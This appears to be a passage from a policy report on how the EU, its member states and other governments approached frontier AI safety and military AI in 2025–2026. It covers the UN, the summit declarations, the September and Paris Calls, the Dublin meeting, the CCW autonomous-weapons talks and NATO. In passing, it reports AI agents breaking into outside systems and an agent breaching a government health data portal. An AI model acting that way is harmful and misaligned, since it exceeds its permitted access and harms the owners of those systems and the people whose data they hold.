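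An earlier and broader text shows the same division of labour. In November 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the American agency CISA published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, with advice on designing, building, deploying and running AI systems securely. Agencies from 18 countries signed it, including six EU members: Czechia, Estonia, France, Germany, Italy and Poland. Neither ENISA nor the Commission signed. The national agencies were the natural authors because they handle attacks and work with foreign intelligence partners, but the other 21 member states had no one among the signatories.

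## The United Nations and the 2026 calls for a global AI agreement

France could not persuade all seven G7 governments to back a group on frontier AI. The United Nations has 193 member countries, including all 27 EU member states, each with its own seat and vote. The EU itself is only an observer. During 2026 its representatives used that position to argue for international cooperation on AI. By the autumn several European leaders were calling for a global agreement, although they did not all back the same text.

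### A right to speak but no vote

A General Assembly resolution of May 2011 gives the EU more rights than most observers have. Its representatives may speak early in a debate, alongside those of other large groups of countries, and may take part in the general debate each September. They can circulate documents and present proposals that the EU's member states have agreed on. They cannot vote, co-sponsor a resolution or nominate candidates, and the Assembly votes on an EU proposal only if a UN member country requests a vote.

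The Union therefore relies on its member states to vote for its positions. Together they have about one vote in seven, a substantial bloc when they agree.

Three speakers have delivered statements on AI at the UN "on behalf of the European Union and its Member States". Denmark's mission did so in August 2025, when the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of governments and outside participants. Latvia's foreign minister spoke in September 2025. Roberto Viola, the Commission's director-general for communications and technology, read the EU's statement at the Dialogue's first meeting, held in Geneva in July 2026 (EEAS, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

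The speaker changes because the treaties name no single representative for a subject that falls partly within the Union's powers and partly within the member states'. The words "and its Member States" reflect this division, and the speaker can come from either the Union or a member state. Denmark held the Council's rotating presidency in the second half of 2025, which probably explains why its diplomats spoke while governments were setting up the new bodies. Latvia did not hold the presidency, so its minister was presumably standing in for the High Representative or a commissioner, as ministers sometimes do.

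By July 2026 the discussion had moved on to how to govern AI, and the Commission enforces the EU's own law on that. Ireland had just taken over the presidency, but Viola spoke, with the EU's ambassador, Deike Potzel, beside him, according to the EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). The change of speaker matters little for the content, since the governments agree on a common statement beforehand. It may matter afterwards, when a foreign diplomat who wants to follow up has to work out which office to call.

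### What the Union asked of the UN

More than 170 countries sent representatives to the Geneva Dialogue. Viola asked above all for better evidence. He argued that the political debate on AI was moving faster than the research, and that governments were making important decisions based on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure. He wanted the Scientific Panel to supply a common set of facts and to work free of outside influence.

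He hoped the Dialogue would clarify shared concerns, consider the needs of different regions and help start or expand practical solutions, with people from outside government taking an active part. He said little about security, except that recent developments in frontier AI had shown the importance of "timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness".

Viola asked for evidence, not for a treaty, a new institution or compulsory tests. The request was modest for the representative of a Union that already has an AI law and an office to supervise models. But the 27 member governments could accept it without first agreeing on what a global agreement should contain.

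António Costa, the president of the European Council, went further when he spoke for the Union at the General Assembly on 24 September. He called for AI governance that was "accountable, transparent and regulated", according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts*. He also said that people must stay in control and set a safe pace of development, and that a few large companies could not regulate the industry, according to Infobae's *El presidente del Consejo Europeo pide en la ONU que países controlen* (2026).

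Costa wanted the UN to play a central role in setting standards, through the Panel, the Dialogue and the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. Three months earlier, the Union had joined Pax Silica, whose designer, Jacob Helberg, wants an American alternative to that compact. The Union can support both Pax Silica and the compact because neither is binding.

### The AI summits

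The Union has a stronger position at the AI summits, which governments hold outside the UN. It signs there in its own name, and was one of 29 signatories of the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, along with France, Germany, the United States and China, according to Pinsent Masons' *Global powers sign Bletchley declaration on AI safety*.

At Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the Union agreed that frontier AI could create severe risks by helping non-state groups develop or use chemical or biological weapons. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain as separate signatories from the Union, but does not list China. China, the Union and Germany signed the closing declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not, according to MIA's *US and UK opt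 out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025).

In February 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology and security, endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration on behalf of the Union. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) highlights a passage on sharing AI's benefits with all of humanity. During the visit, Virkkunen also launched an office that will connect European companies with Indian technology workers, and a competition to develop large European AI models.

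The Union has kept its seat at the AI summits as their hosts and subjects changed. Other governments can learn little from its signature on the New Delhi text about how it would handle a dangerous model, because the summits by then covered much more than AI's dangers. After AI agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, some leaders wanted a text about frontier risks again.

### Three demands in September

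Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026, during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. It contains three demands, each addressed to a different audience.

Companies are to develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory tests before a model's release and an independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks. Only governments can make a test mandatory, so this is partly a demand for legislation. The AI Act already requires providers of the most capable models on the EU market to evaluate them. The demand would therefore have a greater effect in countries that leave testing to the companies.

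Governments and "regional organisations" are to develop common standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. The Union is a regional organisation, so it could act on this demand in its own right. Sharing incident reports would be the hardest part for the Commission, because EU law restricts what it may do with information it collects from companies.

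Commission president Ursula von der Leyen asked UN member states, including the Union's own 27, to build on existing bodies and explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, make it possible to verify compliance, and convene governments when models pass certain capability thresholds. The Union is not a UN member state, so she could not vote to create the institution.

The Call is not binding and does not create an agency or specify the thresholds, as the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. Governments would have to negotiate all of that. The thresholds may be the hardest part technically, because the institutes in the testing network have yet to publish common guidance on how to interpret a test result. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative, but he cannot create an agency without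 the member states.

### Who signed the September Call for Europe

The official list of 21 September has 22 names, representing 20 countries and the Commission. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries the next day in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The list includes leaders of eight EU member states: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. Leaders of the other 19, including France, Italy, Poland and Sweden, are not on it.

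France was not on the official list as of 21 September. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted its absence two days later and warned that a missing signature should not be read as opposition. 24 Chasa's *Макрон иска създаване на международна организация за контрол на изкуствения интелект* reported that, soon after the launch, President Emmanuel Macron backed an international AI organisation, which he said was needed to keep the best models from being concentrated in a few hands. This is close to the third demand, although he had not signed at the launch. The list shows only who had signed by 21 September, and other leaders could still add their names.

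Von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission, and it is unclear whether she committed the Union to anything. If the Call counts as a non-binding agreement like the one in the Swiss payments case, she needed the Council's approval to sign it.

The Commission could reply that an open appeal is closer to a speech than to a negotiated memorandum. Any leader could endorse it, nobody paid anything, and most of it calls for action by others. This argument is reasonable, but the second demand weakens it because it calls for specific steps by regional organisations. The judges required approval because signing is itself a policy choice, and that reason also applies to an appeal.

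Whatever the legal answer, her signature made European support look broader than it was. An American or Chinese diplomat could tell from the list that the Commission and Germany wanted governments to explore an international institution, but not whether Italy or Poland did.

### The Paris Call

Macron produced his own text seven weeks later, on 9 November, when he gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. Six countries signed the resulting Paris Call for AI safety and security: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten AI companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), but Google and Meta did not.

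Every country that signed, except France, was already on the September list. Macron had won over several companies but few new governments, and he had lost large ones such as Germany and Spain, which were not among the six.

The United States and China again did not sign, and neither did Britain or Japan. However, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham and Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi joined the discussion. Takaichi favoured more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

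The signatories promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared standards, tools and methods, according to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Libnanews reports that developers also promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. Macron also announced commitments to share alerts after serious incidents.

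The companies' signatures are the main advance on the September Call, in which governments made demands of firms that had not signed it. If a developer has publicly promised outside testing and a means of shutting its models down, governments can hold it to those promises.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call is too weak. The criticism has merit because the text sets no shared limits on risk, according to Stanciuc, and the French presidency's announcement mentioned neither a timetable nor sanctions. A company could find that its new model is very good at breaking into computers, publish the result, release the model anyway and still claim to have kept its commitments.

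Sanctions were always unlikely in a text that companies sign voluntarily. They are also less necessary in Europe, where the Commission can already fine providers that break the AI Act. The lack of shared limits is more serious because the Act does not fill that gap. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers largely set their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable.

The Union was not among the first signatories of the Call, so three member states promised without it to help build an evaluation framework for models that only the Commission supervises within the Union. They broke no obvious rule, because the Call is not a treaty and the Union had no agreed position for them to contradict. But the AI Office decides what counts as a proper evaluation under EU law, so the framework will have little legal effect in the Union unless the Office accepts its methods.

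### Before the leaders met

The debate inside the Union had begun in late June, when dozens of members of the European Parliament, led by the Dutch member Reinier van Lanschot, asked Costa to call a special summit on AI. In a report that the Commission had requested, more than 100 frontier AI experts also urged leaders to treat the subject as a top priority. Costa announced on 2 July that he would put it on the agenda, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ προετοιμάζει συζήτηση κορυφής για την ασφάλεια και την AI* (2026).

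Until then, leaders' discussions of AI had mostly been about how much to simplify the Union's rules. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called in June 2025 for a pause in a central part of them. Belgium's Bart De Wever had criticised European over-regulation, and in April 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had sought an exemption for industrial uses.

Merz nonetheless signed the September Call, which demands mandatory testing. The two positions are compatible, since software that runs a factory machine poses different dangers from a frontier model that can find flaws in almost any computer system. But they suggest that some governments will support strict international rules for a few American and Chinese models more readily than strict rules for their own companies.

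Von der Leyen started with the companies, telling members of Parliament on 16 September that she would invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss how to support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". She also called for international cooperation on testing. According to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026), she was expected to extend that invitation to Canada and Britain, which already work with the Commission in the testing network.

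She could hold a conversation without a mandate but would need one to sign a joint text. Eight days later Costa told the General Assembly that a few companies could not regulate the sector. The two leaders did not contradict each other, because a regulator can encourage companies to slow down while keeping its power over them. But an outsider could have got a different idea of what the Union wanted from each of them.

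### The Dublin meeting of 13 November

The 27 leaders and von der Leyen met in Dublin on 13 November for their first meeting devoted to AI, chaired by Costa. The Irish presidency's *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government* described the format as open discussion. Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, said afterwards that the leaders had aimed to agree on positions of principle rather than take decisions, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Nicușor Dan, după primul summit în care liderii UE au discutat*.

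The guests represented both sides of the argument. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, asked for speed, money and close coordination between governments. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern AI and left Google in 2023, has warned that AI poses profound risks to humanity.

Much of the attention went to investment. Macron wanted Europe to invest more and decide faster, and von der Leyen estimated that technological sovereignty would require at least €500 billion, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). Ireland's prime minister, Micheál Martin, had said beforehand that leaders would also consider how Europe should interact with AI development elsewhere, according to Yeni Şafak's *European leaders gather for informal meeting on AI, Ukraine*.

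Finland and Estonia made the most specific request on security. In a letter before the meeting, they asked for EU-level measures to respond to serious AI incidents and said Europe needed its own capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. They also wanted investment in European frontier models, partly to gain influence over AI's future. Both countries had signed the September Call, so they were asking the EU for something close to what they had requested internationally.

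Dan said someone must still be liable when several AI systems make decisions in a chain, with no human checking each step, and an accident results. He wanted safety without delaying European companies in an intense economic race, but conceded that this was very hard to regulate.

The leaders also discussed international cooperation on the safety of advanced systems. Costa said the Union's experience with the AI Act would help it shape international standards, and named the G7, the G20 and the UN as places to do this, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). The Union is a full member of the G20, has a place in the G7 but never holds its presidency, and has no vote at the UN. The leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 in Alden Biesen, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

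### Hungary's proposal and the ministers' replies

Telecoms ministers discussed AI safety in Brussels on 1 December, after two announcements had raised the pressure on them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published an essay that renewed his call to slow frontier development and proposed new laws. Anthropic had also published results from an unreleased Claude model on the mathematics behind encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of specialists, found that the results did not break the US standards.

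Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, said the whole Union should speak with one voice and promote an international agreement, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*, which relays a Politico report. He wanted governments to go beyond studies and ministerial statements. He also thought that companies' voluntary promises were not enough and that European countries would achieve far more together than separately, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026).

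In an informal paper in October, Hungary had proposed a network of national contact points for cases in which a company loses control of a model, and a team of independent evaluators with security clearance. Tanács called these evaluators the Frontier AI Safety Team. They would be European experts who join while a model is still in development, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop the work. Greece has made a separate proposal on testing.

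Governments could name contact points within weeks, because that requires little more than telephone numbers and people to answer the calls. A power to stop development would be harder to establish. The AI Act exempts research done before a model reaches the market, so the team would need a new legal basis. Most of the laboratories it would want to enter are in the United States, and an international agreement could give it access to them only if the United States joined.

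The other ministers gave Hungary varying degrees of support:

- **France:** Anne Le Hénanff wanted Europe to play an important part in creating a framework. She rejected the idea that AI safety is the business of some regions and not of others.
- **Estonia:** Liisa-Ly Pakosta said that AI-driven propaganda, autonomous weapons and other new risks required a global understanding.
- **Germany:** Karsten Wildberger thought that governments should take the companies' calls for a slowdown seriously. He did not think Europe could make that decision while it was still trying to catch up.
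- **Poland:** Dariusz Standerski, a deputy minister, said legislation was not the solution. He preferred more investment in cybersecurity and an automatic response to attacks.

Virkkunen spoke for the Commission about strong cybersecurity and close coordination between governments and industry. Neither Newsbomb nor UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports her giving a view on Hungary's proposed international agreement. Her view matters because Hungary cannot open treaty talks on the Union's behalf, and the Commission would normally have to recommend them.

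The number of governments that had to agree would also depend on the subject. An agreement on testing commercial models could probably go ahead with a qualified majority, so Poland's doubts alone would not stop it. The autonomous weapons Pakosta mentioned belong largely to foreign and defence policy, which usually requires unanimity, so ministers who call for "one voice" on both subjects would need two different procedures.

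### The US–China dialogue

While Europeans discussed whom a global agreement should include, the United States and China began talks between themselves. After President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced on 25 September that the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The next exchange is due by November. The two countries also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

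The Chinese version, published the next day, is almost identical but calls it an AI dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the same technology. Both governments described the aim as "to exchange views on risks and benefits", which commits them to very little. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology exactly where it was, while Xi spoke of keeping it under human control.

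Neither the European Union nor any of its member states has a seat in this dialogue. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

American specialists interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the dialogue might lead the two governments to notify each other of incidents, but did not expect it to produce comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites or other online resources in either country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

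Triolo also said the channel would first require each government to have a domestic system that obliges major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when an incident is serious enough to pass on, and appoint technical staff to share the reports. He thought the channel could remain useful in periods of tension if both sides protected sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

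### Whether a European initiative still matters

There is a good case that Europe's participation does not matter much. American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and Europe has very few laboratories at that level. If the United States and China agreed to slow development, other countries would benefit without signing anything. If they refused, a European agreement could not force them to slow down. Wildberger's remark that Europe cannot take this decision is accurate about the pace of research.

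It is less convincing on incidents. The AI Act already requires providers of the most capable models on the EU market to report serious incidents to the AI Office, so the Union has the kind of domestic reporting system that Triolo considers the first requirement for an international channel. If other governments adopted the EU's definition of a serious incident, or its reporting form, European rules would shape the exchange of warnings even though Europe builds few of the models. The American administration may prefer to write its own rules, especially as it has repeatedly criticised European regulation.

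Europeans also have their own reason to want a wider channel. Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, so harm can reach a country outside the US–China talks. The US and Chinese announcements don't oblige either government to warn other countries. A network of European contact points, open to countries such as Canada, Norway and Australia, would reduce this gap without waiting for the US and China to act. But it would still learn only what the companies or the US government chose to reveal about unreleased American models.

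European leaders backed three separate proposals between September and December 2026, which weakens Europe's claim to lead such an effort. The Commission president and the leaders of eight member states signed one appeal, three member states signed another, and Hungary promoted a third plan. Finland and the Netherlands were the only member states to back both appeals. The three proposals overlap enough on independent testing and incident reporting that the 27 governments could probably combine them, and work on any of them could begin without a new treaty.

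The G20 may be a better place than the UN to present the result. According to Stanciuc, Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The United States and China both belong to the group, and the Union is a full member, so its representatives could put a text forward without going through a member state. The G20 works by consensus, so Washington or Beijing could block an agreement there as well. The leaders' meeting on 5 February gives the Union an early chance to settle what it wants from the British presidency.

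## Military AI talks and NATO

Member states guard their role most closely in military AI, which includes the autonomous weapons that Estonia's minister raised in Brussels on 1 December. Governments discuss military AI mainly through the REAIM summits, a political declaration led by the United States, and talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. The EU is not a signatory or party to any of them. It speaks in Geneva, but only after its 27 governments have agreed on the wording, because the EU treaties leave national security to member states and usually require unanimity on foreign policy.

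### REAIM without the Baltic states

The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023, and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024. Spain's foreign and defence ministries jointly organised the third in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026).

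The outcome document of the REAIM summit in Spain, "Pathways to Action", is non-binding. Particle News' *35 nations back military AI principles at REAIM Spain summit* reports that it contains 20 principles and emphasises human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and for decisions to use force. According to its opening paragraph (REAIM, 2026), military AI carries risks but can also keep soldiers out of danger, help protect civilians and support quicker, better-informed decisions if armed forces apply it appropriately. Because the text recognises both benefits and risks, defence ministries that are buying such systems and governments that mainly fear them can both sign it.

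Delegates from 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the document at the summit. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 countries, including every EU member except Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. Four of these five border Russia or Belarus, so their governments may be reluctant to endorse limits that Russia will ignore. But Finland, which has a long border with Russia, and Ukraine, which is at war with it, both endorsed the document. Some of the five may also just be slow to endorse it, since ten countries joined the list after the summit.

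The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced military AI, declined to endorse the text. Both had endorsed the call to action in The Hague, but China had not joined the United States in endorsing the Seoul document. Most European countries have continued to support the summits.

The Union is not on the Spanish list either. EU law did not prevent it from endorsing a non-binding text, provided that the Council approved. The Council does consider such requests on military subjects. In September 2026, its disarmament officials were considering a Commission plan to join a declaration on clearing mines in Ukraine. An endorsement of the REAIM text would have been harder to obtain. If the Council had treated it as foreign and security policy, each of the five governments that had not endorsed the text would have had to agree to the Union endorsing it on behalf of all 27 member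 states, or at least abstain.

### The American declaration

The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first REAIM summit and published a revised version in November 2023. A year later, 58 states had endorsed it, including most EU member states, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania among them, but the Union itself had not.

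Endorsing governments say that their armed forces should review new AI weapons for legality and have senior officials oversee the uses with the gravest consequences. They should train operators to understand a system's limits, so that people do not trust its output too readily. They should also test systems for well-defined uses and be able to switch off any that behave unexpectedly. An early version of the text also asked states to keep humans in control of decisions on using nuclear weapons, but the final version dropped this.

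These promises cover how a state runs its own forces, which partly explains the Union's absence. The Union has no army, and its military missions use soldiers whom the member states lend and can withdraw.

After the states endorsing the declaration met in Maryland in March 2024, Austria began leading a working group on oversight, and Portugal and Canada began jointly leading one on accountability. In these roles, the two EU member states could shape how other armies interpret the declaration's commitments, which the Union had no standing to do.

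The Baltic states' choices suggest another explanation for the gap at A Coruña. They endorsed a text that the United States had written but did not endorse one that it had refused. Governments that rely on American troops for their defence may not want to sign military commitments that the United States rejects, although none of the three seems to have given this reason in public.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

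The Geneva talks could produce law. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers through separate protocols. The convention has 128 parties, including all 27 EU member states. Only states may join, so the Union cannot become a party.

Since the mid-2010s, the parties have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, chaired a group of governmental experts on the subject from 2024 to 2026. The group spent 30 days in formal meetings on one draft and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

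In den Bosch described the result a few days later to the preparatory meeting for the treaty's Review Conference, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed elements include:

- a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon
- a requirement of human judgment and control, with details of how people exercise it
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on understanding its likely effects
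- measures on responsibility and accountability

The experts left open whether these elements should become a treaty, a political declaration or something else. Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. It still wanted the parties to start negotiating a binding protocol based on the elements, and warned that another mandate only for discussion would settle nothing. Russia wanted the experts' group to remain a forum for discussion. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought each state should decide how humans control its weapons.

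Most governments' positions were closer to Austria's. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea cast the five votes against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The CCW, however, decides by consensus, so three or four determined governments can block what the other 120 want.

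The Review Conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise. The parties gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty remained possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate one.

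The mandate goes further than Russia had asked for in September, because the experts must write an instrument and not only discuss one. It is much less than Austria wanted. The experts could spend two years on a text and then fail to agree that it should be binding.

No EU member state voted against the October resolution, but some had been ready to negotiate sooner than others. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria and Ireland were among the countries that declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft in a 2025 working paper (Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, 2025). Just over 40 states supported that step at the start of the experts' March 2026 session. By the end of the week the number had passed 70, according to the peace organisation WILPF, after a group of African states joined. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty,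 counted 66 parties to the convention among the supporters, about half the convention's membership. Many other governments, possibly including several in the EU, would discuss rules but not commit to negotiating.

### An observer with a disputed right to speak

The Union takes part in CCW meetings as an observer, which lets it submit papers and make statements. Even this limited role depends on procedure, which Russia has disputed for years.

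At the preparatory meeting, Russia complained that observers had used earlier sessions to make politicised accusations against states. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), Russia argued that the rules give "non-governmental entities, including regional entities" no automatic right to speak. It said it would accept their participation this time if they kept to subjects they specialise in and accused nobody. It also noted that EU countries had disliked an earlier compromise on this. The regional entities seem to include the Union, which has repeatedly condemned Russia's conduct in Ukraine.

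The chair confirmed the rules of procedure without adopting Russia's conditions, but also confirmed the long-standing practice that observers speak after the parties. The EU therefore tends to speak late in a debate, when several member states may already have stated their positions.

The European Union, an observer, lost its chance to speak at the annual meeting of November 2025. The European Union (2025) and eight neighbouring countries had submitted a working paper for the general debate, but the parties had agreed to a shortened format. The meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The states also lost their chance to speak, but they still took the decisions, including setting the dates of the Review Conference.

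### What 27 governments can agree to say

The most general EU language comes from an informal Security Council meeting on AI in April 2025. It was an "Arria-formula" meeting, where no decisions are taken and non-members can contribute. The EU's representative, speaking for the Union and its member states, said that AI and autonomy in weapons were already changing conflict. The EEAS's *EU Statement* (2025) calls for principles, norms and regulations "anchored in human rights" and for a balance between useful and harmful applications. It then covers cybersecurity and the Global Digital Compact.

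The word "regulations" can mean a treaty to an Austrian diplomat and national rules for each army to a Polish or French one. Seven candidate countries, including Ukraine, also aligned themselves with the statement. They would have been less likely to do so if it had specified which weapons to ban.

By the autumn of 2025 the Union was using more definite language on autonomous weapons. In the EEAS's *EU Statement -- UN General Assembly 1st Committee*, delivered to the disarmament committee, the Union insists that people must keep "context-appropriate human judgment and control" over these weapons and remain accountable for using force. It supports a "two-tier approach", under which states would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest. It names the CCW as the right forum and expects "concrete results" there by the end of 2026.

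Each phrase leaves some room for interpretation. "Context-appropriate" allows looser control over a system that shoots down missiles at sea than over one that targets people in a city. The EU says the two-tier approach "offers a path" to "possible" prohibition and regulation, which is weaker than demanding either. "Concrete results" could mean a treaty, a mandate or an agreed report. When the Review Conference produced a two-year mandate but no treaty, governments that wanted more and governments that wanted less could both say the EU's expectation had been met.

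This wording has to cover the positions of both Austria and the Netherlands. Austria says that humans must "always" remain in control, and wants a protocol that draws a line between the acceptable and the unacceptable. In *UNGA 1C80*, the Dutch government starts from the "military necessity" of autonomous capabilities. It insists that they comply with the laws of war and accepts that new measures are needed where existing law falls short. One of its reasons is that clear measures would give industry a framework for responsible innovation.

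Austria and the Netherlands both oppose letting machines kill without human responsibility. They differ mainly on urgency and on how much military usefulness should count. The Netherlands was also chairing the experts' group, which gave it reason to avoid saying what form an instrument should take. The EU text includes the position they share, human control under the laws of war, but omits the Austrian "always" and the Dutch "military necessity".

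Agreeing on even this much takes time. The Austrian parliament's register of EU documents lists the drafts of common conclusions that the Council's disarmament group prepared for the Review Conference. The first, the Council of the EU's *Initial draft Council Conclusions on the Seventh Review Conference* (2026), is dated 12 May. Twelve governments sent written comments, and Poland did so five times, more than any other. After six revisions, the group circulated a version on 22 September under a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless a government objects before a deadline. The drafts are restricted, so the public cannot see which sentences governments disagreed on. The conclusions were to cover the whole convention, including mines, so some of the comments may have been about subjects other than AI.

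Four months is quick for 27 governments to agree on a position on weapons, but far too slow for a reply in a negotiation that finishes overnight, as the one in Geneva did. On the last evening, a national delegation could phone its capital and accept new wording, while the EU's delegation could only repeat what the governments had already approved.

### NATO's rules and its secrets

Most EU member states make their military plans for AI in NATO. Twenty-three of the alliance's 32 members belong to the EU, and the other four EU states, Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta, are outside NATO. The EU has no seat in the alliance, but its leaders attend NATO summits and some ministers' meetings by invitation.

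NATO adopted its first AI strategy in October 2021 and published a summary. It contains six principles for military AI:

- **Lawfulness:** the use of AI complies with national and international law.
- **Responsibility and accountability:** identifiable people answer for its use.
- **Explainability and traceability:** people can understand and review how a system reaches its results.
- **Reliability:** the system has defined uses, and its users have tested it for them.
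- **Governability:** people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.
- **Bias mitigation:** developers and users try to reduce unintended bias.

The allies revised NATO's AI strategy in July 2024 to address generative AI and AI-made disinformation. They also wanted an alliance-wide network of facilities for testing military AI. A review board created in 2022 is working to turn the strategy's principles into practical standards. The strategy is not a treaty, and each ally applies the principles to its own forces.

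Unlike REAIM, NATO can exert influence by buying and running its own systems. In 2025 it acquired a version of Maven for its operational command. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines battlefield data and helps commanders plan. A common purchase can do more than a declaration to make armies work in the same way, because officers from different countries train on the same tool. It also makes European forces more dependent on American technology. A related concern arose at the alliance's Ankara summit in July 2026, where access to American AI models became an issue.

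The EU and NATO have cooperated more closely since a joint declaration in 2016. A third declaration, in January 2023, added emerging technologies to the areas of cooperation. Staff from both organisations meet regularly, brief each other and invite each other to exercises. In 2016 their computer emergency teams agreed to exchange technical information about cyberattacks, such as the traces an attacker leaves behind.

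Classified material is much harder to share. The EU and NATO have had an agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 2003, but NATO passes classified documents only to EU states that are in the alliance or have joined its Partnership for Peace and signed a security agreement with it. Cyprus meets neither condition. Türkiye, a NATO member since 1952, does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus and can block any change, since NATO decides by consensus. Cyprus can veto closer links between Türkiye and the EU's defence bodies.

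As a result, the EU's and NATO's ambassadors can hold formal joint meetings with all members present on very few subjects. They often meet informally instead, and staff exchange mostly unclassified papers. Both Cyprus and Türkiye endorsed the REAIM text in 2026, so the dispute does not stop them from supporting the same principles, but it does restrict the classified information that the EU and NATO can share with each other.

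If a NATO command discovered that a hostile army was using a commercial AI model to plan attacks on railways, the defence ministries of the 23 EU states in NATO could receive the classified report. The Commission, which could question the model's provider, might get only a summary without the classified details, or nothing. The four EU states outside the alliance would depend on what individual allies chose to tell them. The gap affects the EU's institutions more than most of its governments, which helps to explain why few governments treat it as urgent.

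Even if the Cyprus dispute were resolved, the United States could refuse to let NATO pass American intelligence reports to a regulator, because the country that collected a piece of intelligence normally decides who may see it.

### Paying for military AI

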